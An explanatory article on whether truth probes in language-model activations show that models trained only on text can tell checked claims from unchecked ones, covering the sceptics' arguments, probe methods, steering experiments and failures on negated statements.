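# Whether truth signals inside language models show that they can tell checked claims from unchecked ones

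## The claim that text learners cannot tell checked from unchecked statements

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text from a vast store of human writing, in which measured facts, guesses, honest mistakes and lies are mixed together, mostly without labels. Researchers disagree about whether a text learner, meaning a system trained only to predict human-written text and with no contact with the things the text describes, can tell statements that somebody checked against the world from those that nobody did. Recent experiments show that a simple classifier can often separate true statements from false ones using the numbers that a model computes while it processes them. How strongly this evidence counts against the sceptics depends on what they claim and on what the classifier detects.

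### Predicting the next word

In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (The units are really tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, but *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses "words" for simplicity, and the difference matters little here.) The training program then compares the prediction with the word the author wrote and adjusts the model to give that word a higher probability. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it: about 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth, and close to zero for near certainty.

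Nothing in that formula refers to truth. Suppose a hundred passages contain the words "Compared with its year, a day on Mercury is". Seventy continue with "shorter", which is wrong, and thirty with "longer", which is right. If the model has no other clues, its average penalty is lowest, about 0.61, when it gives "shorter" a probability of 70 per cent. Giving the correct word 90 per cent would raise the penalty to about 1.64. A measured fact and a confident error are the same kind of training target, and the more common one carries more weight.

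The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes this point with three prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire", and follows "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer concerns the real world, the second an invented world, and the third only the wording of a rhyme, but in each case the model's task is to find the words that are likely to follow in the corpus. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in the training text come with no true or false labels, and that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, adds that a large corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", and that a model would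 produce some errors even if the corpus held none.

### Checked and true

A checked claim is a statement that someone compared with the world, by measurement, test, observation or record. A checked claim can still be false, and an unchecked one can be true, because the definition concerns only the statement's history.

Shanahan supplies a good basic case in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). Somebody asks whether the pot over there is full of water, and a person walks across, looks in and reports back. Four people might all report that the pot is full:

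| How the report came about | Checked? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified measurement: Anna lifts the lid and sees water up to the rim | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky guess: Ben answers from the next room without looking, and happens to be right | No | Yes |
| Faulty measurement: Carla reads a gauge that has stuck at "full", while the pot is half empty | Yes | No |
| Rumour: Dev repeats what he heard in the corridor, where nobody had looked either, and the pot is empty | No | No |

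If Dev's rumour had turned out true, it would belong with Ben's guess. All four people use the same words, so a text learner cannot tell from the sentence "The pot is full" alone whether it came from Anna or Dev. It has to go by whatever else is on the page.

Shanahan lists several ways people can check a claim: looking for themselves, consulting a reference work, asking somebody knowledgeable, thinking the matter through and arguing it out with others. Only the first compares the claim directly with the world. A reference work relies on somebody else having made that comparison, which they may not have done. Educated people acquired much of what they would call knowledge this way.

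### The sceptics' case

The claim has its roots in an argument that predates language models. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward), argued that an AI system can build up knowledge, and keep it in good order, only as far as it is able to check what it knows without human help. He was criticizing the large hand-built databases of the time, which might contain the statement "Birds have wings" but had no way to check whether it was true.

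Sutton extended the criticism to language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. "There's no ground truth in large language models", he said. A system that predicts events can check its predictions against what happens. On Sutton's account, a language model instead predicts what a person would say and never gets feedback from the world. Patel objected that next-word prediction is also a prediction followed by a correction. Sutton replied that the next word is something for the model to say, not something that happens in the world in response.

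In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, another reinforcement-learning researcher, had already considered what would happen to an agent trained on the human thoughts and expert answers of an earlier time. Trained on those from 5,000 years ago, it might reason about a physical problem in terms of spirits, and on those from 1,000 years ago, in terms of God. They argue that people left those ways of thinking behind by running experiments, and that an agent without similar contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

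Sutton objects that language models have no goals and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. This objection is wider than the claim at issue here, since a model could sort checked statements from unchecked ones perfectly and still have both faults. According to Jin Yezi's report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026), he made the narrower point in his talk at the 2026 World AI Conference, saying that models without goals and reward cannot verify for themselves whether information is true. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026) reports that he exempts systems that add some means of evaluation, such as AlphaProof, whose mathematical steps a formal system can check, and Claude Code, whose programs either run or fail. The claim therefore concerns only what a system can get from text alone, and many current AI products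 fall outside it.

Shanahan's version bears most directly on the laboratory evidence because it concerns a model's internal mechanisms. He wrote in 2022 that whatever mechanisms a bare language model uses to predict words "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of those words, because the model has no access to any external reality to measure them against. Two years later he explained that he was urging care with words like "belief" and had not meant to reduce such systems to "just" predictors. He also thinks less caution is needed as developers give a system cameras, tools or a body.

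Recent papers make this claim more bluntly. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that a model distinguishes more likely continuations from less likely ones, not true from false, whereas people check claims against evidence and revise them. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) says that truth and accuracy are not relevant criteria for a language model's responses.

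In its strongest form, the claim is that training does not lead a text learner to sort statements by whether anyone checked them, and that a model that seems to do so is sorting them by how they sound. Training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, and a sentence usually does not show whether anyone checked it. Where an error is widespread and well phrased, the model earns the same reward for reproducing it as for reproducing a measurement. The claim still allows for models that are right most of the time. A sceptic will say that a model correctly answers "Neil Armstrong" because the people who wrote about the Moon landing mostly had it right, and that they deserve the credit.

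### Traces of checking in text

One argument against this claim is that checking tends to leave traces in the text. People who have measured something often report the instrument, the sample, the date and the margin of error, while people repeating a rumour are more likely to write "I heard that". The numbers in a results table depend partly on the world, so modelling the process that produced them helps a system predict them. Speakers also differ in reliability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) bases its experiments on the tendency of speakers to be consistently more or less truthful, which would make the accuracy of one sentence a clue to the accuracy of the next. In the Mercury example, a model that could recognise the thirty better-informed passages from the surrounding text would not have to give "shorter" a probability of 70 per cent every time.

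Patel put a related argument to Sutton, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out by reasoning alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely. Generations of hunters tried different methods, and the young imitated the ones that survived. An imitator can thus inherit the results of many tests without having tested anything. Sutton accepted the account of seal hunting but regarded imitation as a small layer on top of trial and error.

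*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to *Epistemological Fault Lines*, objects that the sceptics compare a human who has a whole biological, social and institutional environment with a bare text generator. The objection seems fair, since a person who learned at school that Burundi lies south of Rwanda has probably never checked it either. It does not settle the matter, though, because that person could check, and because signs of care in a text are easy to fake. An invented study can also report a sample size and a margin of error. The disagreement therefore depends on how reliably these signs accompany real checking, and on whether next-word prediction leads a model to use them. Experiments can address both questions.

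### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. These activations would have to contain any information about truth that the model uses to make its prediction.

A probe is a small classifier that detects information in a model's activations. The researcher collects statements, labels each one true or false, runs them through the model and stores the activations from a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe to weight those activations so that true statements get high scores and false ones low scores, and tests it on statements that were not in the training data. Training the probe does not change the model. Any pattern in the activations that separates the two groups is called a truth signal, even if it tracks something other than truth.

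Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs of one true and one false statement, the probe ranks eight correctly and one incorrectly, because the false statement at 0.6 scores above the true one at 0.4. Its AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0 also separates the groups without error, but it scores every false statement above every true one.

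Base models are a cleaner test of this claim than chat models. A base model has learned only from predicting text. A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant, and Silver and Sutton describe much of that training as people judging the model's answers or choosing the best of several. Judges who know the subject or look things up will tend to prefer accurate answers, so a truth signal in a chat model might come from their checking rather than from the text.

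### From probing results to the conclusion

Getting from a successful probe to the conclusion that text learners can tell checked claims from unchecked ones takes four steps.

1. **Activations separate true from false.** *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) lists six studies, published between 2023 and 2025, that locate directions in activation space which go with truth. The step requires that the separation hold for statements unlike those the probe learned from. It also has to cope with statements on which a model has too little to go on. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement as true for a model if the knowledge acquired in training gives it a probability above some threshold, as false if its negation passes a threshold, and as neither if both fall short.

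2. **What they separate is truth and not a stand-in.** In ordinary text, truth goes together with style, topic and how often a statement occurs, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* warns. Each of these is a possible confounder, a property that accompanies truth in the probe's training data and that the probe may have learned instead.

3. **The separation comes from text.** The researcher who labels the statements knows which are true, and the probe learns from those labels. The step requires that the distinction was already there in the model and that the labels only helped to find it. It also requires that the model acquired the distinction from predicting text and not from later training on human judgements.

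4. **Separating true from false amounts to separating checked from unchecked.** Ben's lucky guess and Carla's stuck gauge are the hard cases here. A perfect detector of truth would accept the guess and reject the reading, although Carla checked and Ben did not.

### Three candidates for what the signal tracks

If a probe does find a stable signal, the signal may track truth, what most people believe or most texts state, or what a reliable-sounding speaker would assert. The last is possible because a model may infer from a passage what type of person is talking. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, widely believed, and something a reliable-sounding speaker would assert, so a probe's accuracy on such sentences does not show which of the three it tracks.

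A better test sentence is "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses as an example of a surprising truth. The statement is correct because Mercury takes about 176 Earth days to go from one sunrise to the next and 88 to circle the Sun, but most people would probably call it false. The test would place the sentence after a page from an astronomy textbook, and then after a well-written school quiz whose author has the fact wrong. A signal that follows truth should mark the sentence as true both times, one that follows common belief should mark it as false both times, and one that follows the speaker should change from true after the textbook to false after the quiz.

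## How probes find a truth direction in a model's activations

At any one layer, a model's activations for a single word are a list of numbers (4,096 in a typical model with seven billion parameters) that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. If true statements lie mostly towards one end of some straight line through that space, and false ones towards the other, the line is a truth direction. Researchers who probe for truth try to use true and false statements that differ in little else, and to test the probe on statements about new topics.

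### Building the statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built most of their true and false statements from tables. For example, a table of chemical elements lists hydrogen's atomic number as 1, which gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". Replacing that number with one from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They did the same for cities, inventions, animals and companies. For a sixth topic, ChatGPT generated well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The full set had 6,084 statements.

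*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses statements that follow stricter templates. They cover the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). The city and Spanish statements also come in versions with "not". Marks and Tegmark kept to facts that their models were very likely to know. If a model has never learned a fact, a probe's failure on that fact isn't evidence of how the model represents truth.

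The wording of matched statements can still reveal which ones are true. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on the words and letter sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. It scored near chance on most topics but 97 to 99 per cent on the number comparisons. For example, a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on number comparisons therefore shows very little about the model.

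### Recording the activations

The researcher keeps only the model's activations at each statement's last token, usually the full stop. These models process text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the entire statement. Using activations from the last word instead would mix up whether the statement is true with which word it ends in. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, statements sometimes clustered together because they ended in "China", whether or not they were true.

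Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect of the final full stop using pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token, so the AUROC before the first layer is exactly 0.5. Any difference between the two full stops in later layers must come from computation over the earlier words. Without the full stop, the average AUROC across six models was already 0.534 before the first layer. At the depth where the signal peaked, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions) carried it more clearly than the other main component of a layer in all fourteen models tested.

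Probes usually work best somewhere in the middle layers. Early layers mostly process wording, and late ones mostly select the next word. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers in each of two models and got the best accuracy at layer 20 in one and layer 16 in the other. At the last layer, accuracy was 6 and 12 percentage points lower. Vicidomini's best results ranged from block 10 of 28 in one model to block 20 of 32 in another. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer where the distance between the true and false groups was largest relative to the spread of statements within each group.

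A probe's accuracy on its training topic is a poor guide to which layer to use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4, but up to layer 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. They ranked both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. Trying many layers and reporting only the best also makes a probe look more accurate than it is. Vicidomini measured this effect by randomly swapping the labels within each pair and repeating the whole search. The best of 29 layers reached an average AUROC of 0.588 on the random labels, compared with 0.938 on the real ones.

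### Fitting the classifier

Write h for the list of activations from one statement, and θ for a list of weights of the same length. Their product θ · h is a single number, which the probe gets by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Logistic regression, the most common choice, turns that number into a probability that the statement is true:

p(h) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

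The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and b is a constant that shifts the boundary. With labels yᵢ, equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the fitting procedure looks for the θ and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

This is the same penalty as in next-word prediction, except that the right answer is now a truth label.

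Marks and Tegmark recommend a method that needs no search at all. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

They call this a mass-mean probe, and others call it the difference of class means. After subtracting the overall average from every activation, the probe calls a statement true if θ · h is above zero. The boundary, where θ · h = 0, is a flat surface at right angles to the truth direction, or a hyperplane. (For test statements of the same kind as the training set, Marks and Tegmark also correct for how the activations vary together, which improves the boundary without changing the direction they are looking for.)

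Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and six statements about cities gave the following values after centring. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Label | Activations h | θ · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Oslo is in Norway. | True | (1, 2) | 10 |
| The city of Lima is in Peru. | True | (3, 2) | 22 |
| The city of Cairo is in Egypt. | True | (5, −1) | 28 |
| The city of Oslo is in Peru. | False | (−1, −2) | −10 |
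| The city of Lima is in Egypt. | False | (−3, −2) | −22 |
| The city of Cairo is in Norway. | False | (−5, 1) | −28 |

Each city and each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so no single name predicts whether a statement is true. The true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (−3, −1), so θ = (6, 2). The last column shows each statement's score under these weights, and all six scores have the correct sign.

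The statement "The chemical symbol for gold is Ag.", from another topic, has activations (−2, 3). Its score is 6 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = −6, and σ(−6) is about 0.002, so the probe correctly classifies it as false (Ag is the symbol for silver).

Logistic regression would misclassify the gold statement. When a straight line can separate the training groups perfectly, as here, the fit approaches the line that leaves the widest gap between them. For these six points, that line has weights in the ratio 3 to 4. These weights classify all six cities correctly, but they give the gold statement a score of 3 × (−2) + 4 × 3 = 6, which is on the true side. The two probes therefore agree on the cities but disagree on the gold statement. Marks and Tegmark warn that a similar error can occur in real models. If the statements also vary in another property whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction,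 logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction because doing so widens the gap.

### Testing on other topics

Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until they had tested it on all six. With activations from Meta's OPT-6.7b, average accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With Meta's later LLaMA2-7b, it was 83 per cent, ranging from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 92 per cent on cities. Both are base models, so human judges had not rewarded either one for accurate answers.

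Asking the model directly worked much worse. Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and then a new statement, and compared its probabilities for "true" and "false". This method did only slightly better than chance, so the activations held information that the model's answers did not reveal. Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels to test whether the probe could memorise its training set. It reached 62.5 per cent accuracy on the shuffled training data and 86.4 per cent on the real data, so most of its success depended on a real pattern. However, the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers and could draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy is evidence of a truth signal but not of a straight truth direction.

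The evidence for a linear truth direction comes from Marks and Tegmark, who studied the LLaMA-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Wording cannot explain this result, because Garg's wording-only classifier, trained on the same comparisons, scored 49 per cent on the Spanish statements, against 97 per cent for the published probes.

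Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for number comparisons in models of three sizes. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, both kinds of comparison separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

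### What the labels contribute

All of these probes learned from labels that researchers supplied, which limits what they can show about the model. Fitting a probe means searching thousands of activation values for any combination that matches the labels, and that combination may play no part in the model's own processing. For example, a model might encode where Lima is and, separately, which country the sentence mentions, but never compare the two. A flexible enough probe could make the comparison itself and classify the statement correctly, although nothing in the model had sorted it as true or false.

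Linear probes reduce this worry because a weighted sum can do little computation. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with random ones. On statements about animals, probes on the randomized model had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while all the probes on the trained model reached 1.0, so the information came from training. The model may still not use that information, as Garg points to several studies showing that a probe can extract information that a model does not use.

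Researchers can rely less on labels by looking for truth through its logical properties. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It starts with a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", written out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true and the other false, but CCS uses no labels showing which is which.

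The most obvious difference between the two texts is that they end in different words. To remove it, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. A probe of the same form as in logistic regression turns what is left into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training then minimises the average over all questions of

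[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + [ min(p⁺, p⁻) ]²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. If both are 0, the second term is 0 but the first is 1. To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example these are 0.9 and 0.8, and their average of 0.85 means "Yes".

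Swapping the two probabilities leaves the penalty at 0.05. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the better one, which uses a little label information and means that no probe can score below 50 per cent. They suggested using compound statements to avoid this, but did not do so in their main results.

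They tried CCS on six models and ten datasets. Leaving out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, it averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Taking the model's own preferred answer, after correcting for any general bias towards one option, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7. In one model, a run of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS stayed above 82. (Burns and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and not the wrong answers.)

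GPT-J's results matter more than the average for the claim about text learners, because GPT-J had learned only from predicting the next word. Several of the other five models had received extra training on question answering or on logical relations between sentences. GPT-J's three figures were 61.7 per cent for CCS, 56.0 for the model's own answers and 78.1 for logistic regression. Many of the questions were also about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive, rather than a fact about the world. The label-free evidence from a model trained only on next-word prediction is therefore positive but weak. Truth is also not the only property that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Common belief does too, since anyone who believes that cats are mammals will usually deny that they are not.

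Vicidomini's method also uses few labels. For each pair of sentences, it subtracts one set of activations from the other, then finds the line along which these differences are largest overall. Reversing a subtraction flips the sign of the difference but leaves it on the same line, so the researcher needs a label only to identify which end of the line corresponds to true sentences. Because someone still had to know some astronomy to pair "The Sun is a star." with "The Sun is a planet.", Vicidomini does not call the method unsupervised.

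### Changing the model's verdict

If a model's output depends on a truth direction, pushing its activations along that direction should change the output. Marks and Tegmark first looked for where in the model to push. They gave it two statements about cities, one labelled TRUE and one labelled FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and measured how much more likely TRUE was than FALSE as the next word. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, to see which ones changed the output.

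Three places in the prompt mattered: the name of the city, the last word and full stop of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The probes used activations from the end of the statement, where the activations could summarize all of it.

The main experiment used statements about Spanish words. It added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from the activations of true ones. The direction was scaled so that adding it would move the average false statement in the training set to the average true one. The score is the share of the gap between the model's outputs on false and true statements that the intervention closes. Suppose the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE averages −0.8 on false statements and +0.8 on true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements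 to +0.56. That closes 1.36 of a gap of 1.6, for a score of 0.85. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

| Trained on | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
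| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons, both directions | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

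A direction learned from the locations of cities can evidently reverse the model's verdict on Spanish vocabulary, so it is unlikely that the probe invented the distinction between true and false. The table also shows that a probe can classify statements accurately using information that the model's verdict hardly depends on. In the 13B model, the logistic-regression probe trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but pushing along its direction closed only 7 per cent of the gap one way and 13 per cent the other. In the 70B model, pushing along the direction found by the same kind of probe closed 54 per cent of the gap one way and all of it the other.

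The result has two limits. First, Marks and Tegmark also got a fairly large effect in the 13B model (0.70 and 0.54) from a direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely wording, so the effect of pushing activations along the truth direction does not prove that it represents truth. Second, their prompt asked the model for a verdict and included labelled examples. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use the direction when asked to judge statements, but not that it sorts statements this way while continuing ordinary text, which is what the sceptics deny.

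### A second dimension for negation

Probes trained on plain statements often fail on sentences with "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) set out to build a detector that works on both. According to a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, they explain the failure by proposing that truth takes up two dimensions. Along one direction, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation, while along the other, true statements with a negation lie on the opposite side from those without one.

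An invented example shows why this trips up a simple probe. Let the first coordinate be the general direction and the second the one that depends on negation:

- "Berlin is the capital of Germany" (true): (1, 2)
- "Berlin is the capital of France" (false): (−1, −2)
- "Berlin is not the capital of France" (true): (1, −2)
- "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" (false): (−1, 2)

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two plain statements has the direction θ = (2, 4). It scores the true negated statement 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and so misclassifies it as false. To separate the two directions, Vicidomini computes the difference of means for plain statements, t₁ = (2, 4), and for negated ones, t₂ = (2, −4). Their sum, (4, 0), points along the general direction, and their difference, (0, 8), points along the other. A probe that uses only the general direction classifies all four statements correctly.

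Real activations behave much like this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, a direction that Vicidomini fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, a nearly perfect inversion. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in models from different families, including Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat, and the base and chat versions of LLaMA3-8B. Its presence in the base version shows that it does not depend on later training as an assistant. Their detector classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. On 52 more realistic scenarios, in which a model tells a lie after some preliminary context, it reached 95 per cent, compared with 79 for logistic regression and 73 for CCS. When a reader asked whether the general direction was a basic feature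 of the model or a blend of several others, they replied that their experiments could not rule out a blend. The features in a blend might not occur together in text unlike any they had tried.

### More varied training and more capable models

Training a probe on more varied data helps to locate the truth direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and tested their probe on kinds of task left out of its training. It reached about 70 per cent accuracy, 14 points more than a probe trained on a single dataset. Variety mattered far more than volume, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results. They worked mainly with LLaMA2-7b-chat but also tested the base version of Mistral-7B. The result suggests that some of what the probe learned applies to unfamiliar tasks,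 but its accuracy was well below the figures for one-line statements about cities.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of probe. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, using the base and chat versions of four Llama models from Meta. The probes carried over to the negated statements on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its chat version. The choice among four probe designs made almost no difference in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes.

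Their standard for success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The trend still fits what Marks and Tegmark saw as model size increased. LLaMA2-7b, whose truth signal did not carry over to negated statements on any topic, is also the model on which Azaria and Mitchell's probe reached 83 per cent on new topics in 2023. The base 70B model already succeeded on five of the six topics, so training as an assistant cannot explain most of the improvement.

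Vicidomini's fourteen models are much smaller, from about half a billion to three billion parameters, and only two had been trained to follow instructions. The test facts came from CounterFact, a standard collection that includes obscure items such as the native languages of minor historical figures. The models completed only 26 to 42 per cent of the facts correctly. A logistic-regression probe using all the activations had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.90. The single direction scored lower in every model, by 0.007 to 0.150. But on 45 pairs of common facts, the single direction reached 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the full probe reached 0.989.

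Vicidomini interprets the results to mean that the truth signal lies mostly in one direction when a model knows a fact, and is fainter and spread over many directions when it does not. If so, the loss from using a single direction should shrink as models know more. Vicidomini reports that it does within each family of models, but some of the published figures don't fit this pattern. The loss falls from 0.141 to 0.118 between the smaller and the larger Llama, but it rises slightly between IBM's two Granite models, although the larger one knows more. In Google's Gemma-2, it drops from 0.098 to 0.007 with instruction training, although the trained version completes slightly fewer facts. The comparison between common and obscure facts is better evidence that a clear truth direction depends on what the model has learned.

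## Where truth probes fail to carry over to new statements and tasks

If a probe has found a general truth signal, it should work on kinds of statements that were not in its training data. Probes often do work on one-line facts about new topics, but they have done much worse on negated sentences, statements that take several steps to evaluate, and statements about things absent from the model's training data. These failures could mean that the probe learned the wrong property, or that the model had not computed whether the statement was true.

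### Negated statements

The first well-known failure was on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b, a base model from Meta with 33 billion parameters. They used the activations at the last word of each statement, in layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60. They then negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again.

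| Test statements | Training data | Accuracy across the three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Science, plain | Plain statements on other topics | 81–83% |
| Science, negated | Plain statements on other topics | 37–41% |
| Science, negated | Plain statements on all topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies, plain | Plain statements on other topics | 72–77% |
| Companies, negated | Plain statements on other topics | 43–56% |
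| Companies, negated | Plain statements on all topics, plus negated science statements | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A probe that was unaffected by "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the plain version right, and would score roughly 18 per cent on the negated science statements. The actual scores lie between these two figures.

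Adding negated sentences to the training data still left the probes only slightly better than guessing. They had trained on the plain version of every test statement and on negations from the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that goes with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. The mix of training data may also partly explain the result. For the science test, it contained 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 plain ones, so a probe could get nearly all the negations wrong with little effect on its overall training accuracy.

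Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's two-dimensional account, published in 2024, addresses this failure. A probe fitted to both plain and negated statements can find the general direction, and theirs did well on both kinds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* later tracked the two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. The direction that reverses with negation therefore looks like a stage in processing a sentence rather than a permanent part of how the model represents truth.

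This cannot fully explain why probes failed in the late layers of LLaMA 30b. The failure may have come from the model itself, since Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements carried over to negated ones much more often in newer and larger Llama models.

### Properties that go with truth

Negation is an easy confounder to remove, because adding "not" to a labelled statement gives a new statement with a known label. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that other confounders are much harder to remove. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes most of what is disputed, vague or unknown, such as their example that a minimum wage of $15 an hour will raise unemployment. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties. A probe would score just as well if it had learned "true and commonly believed", "true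 or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community".

Better test statements can rule out some of these. The statement about Mercury's day and year, for example, separates truth from common belief, but not from what textbooks assert. That would take a statement that textbooks get wrong, and researchers who get their labels from textbooks would mislabel it. A probe that tracked the textbooks would then score higher than one that tracked the truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data may contain such a case. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the data include a statement that humans have five senses, which is not unambiguously true.

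The same problem affects the distinction between checked and unchecked claims. Azaria and Mitchell, who swapped table entries to create false statements, did not deliberately include lucky guesses among the true statements or faulty measurements among the false ones. A probe trained on such data cannot show whether a model distinguishes Anna, who looked into the pot, from Ben, who guessed correctly.

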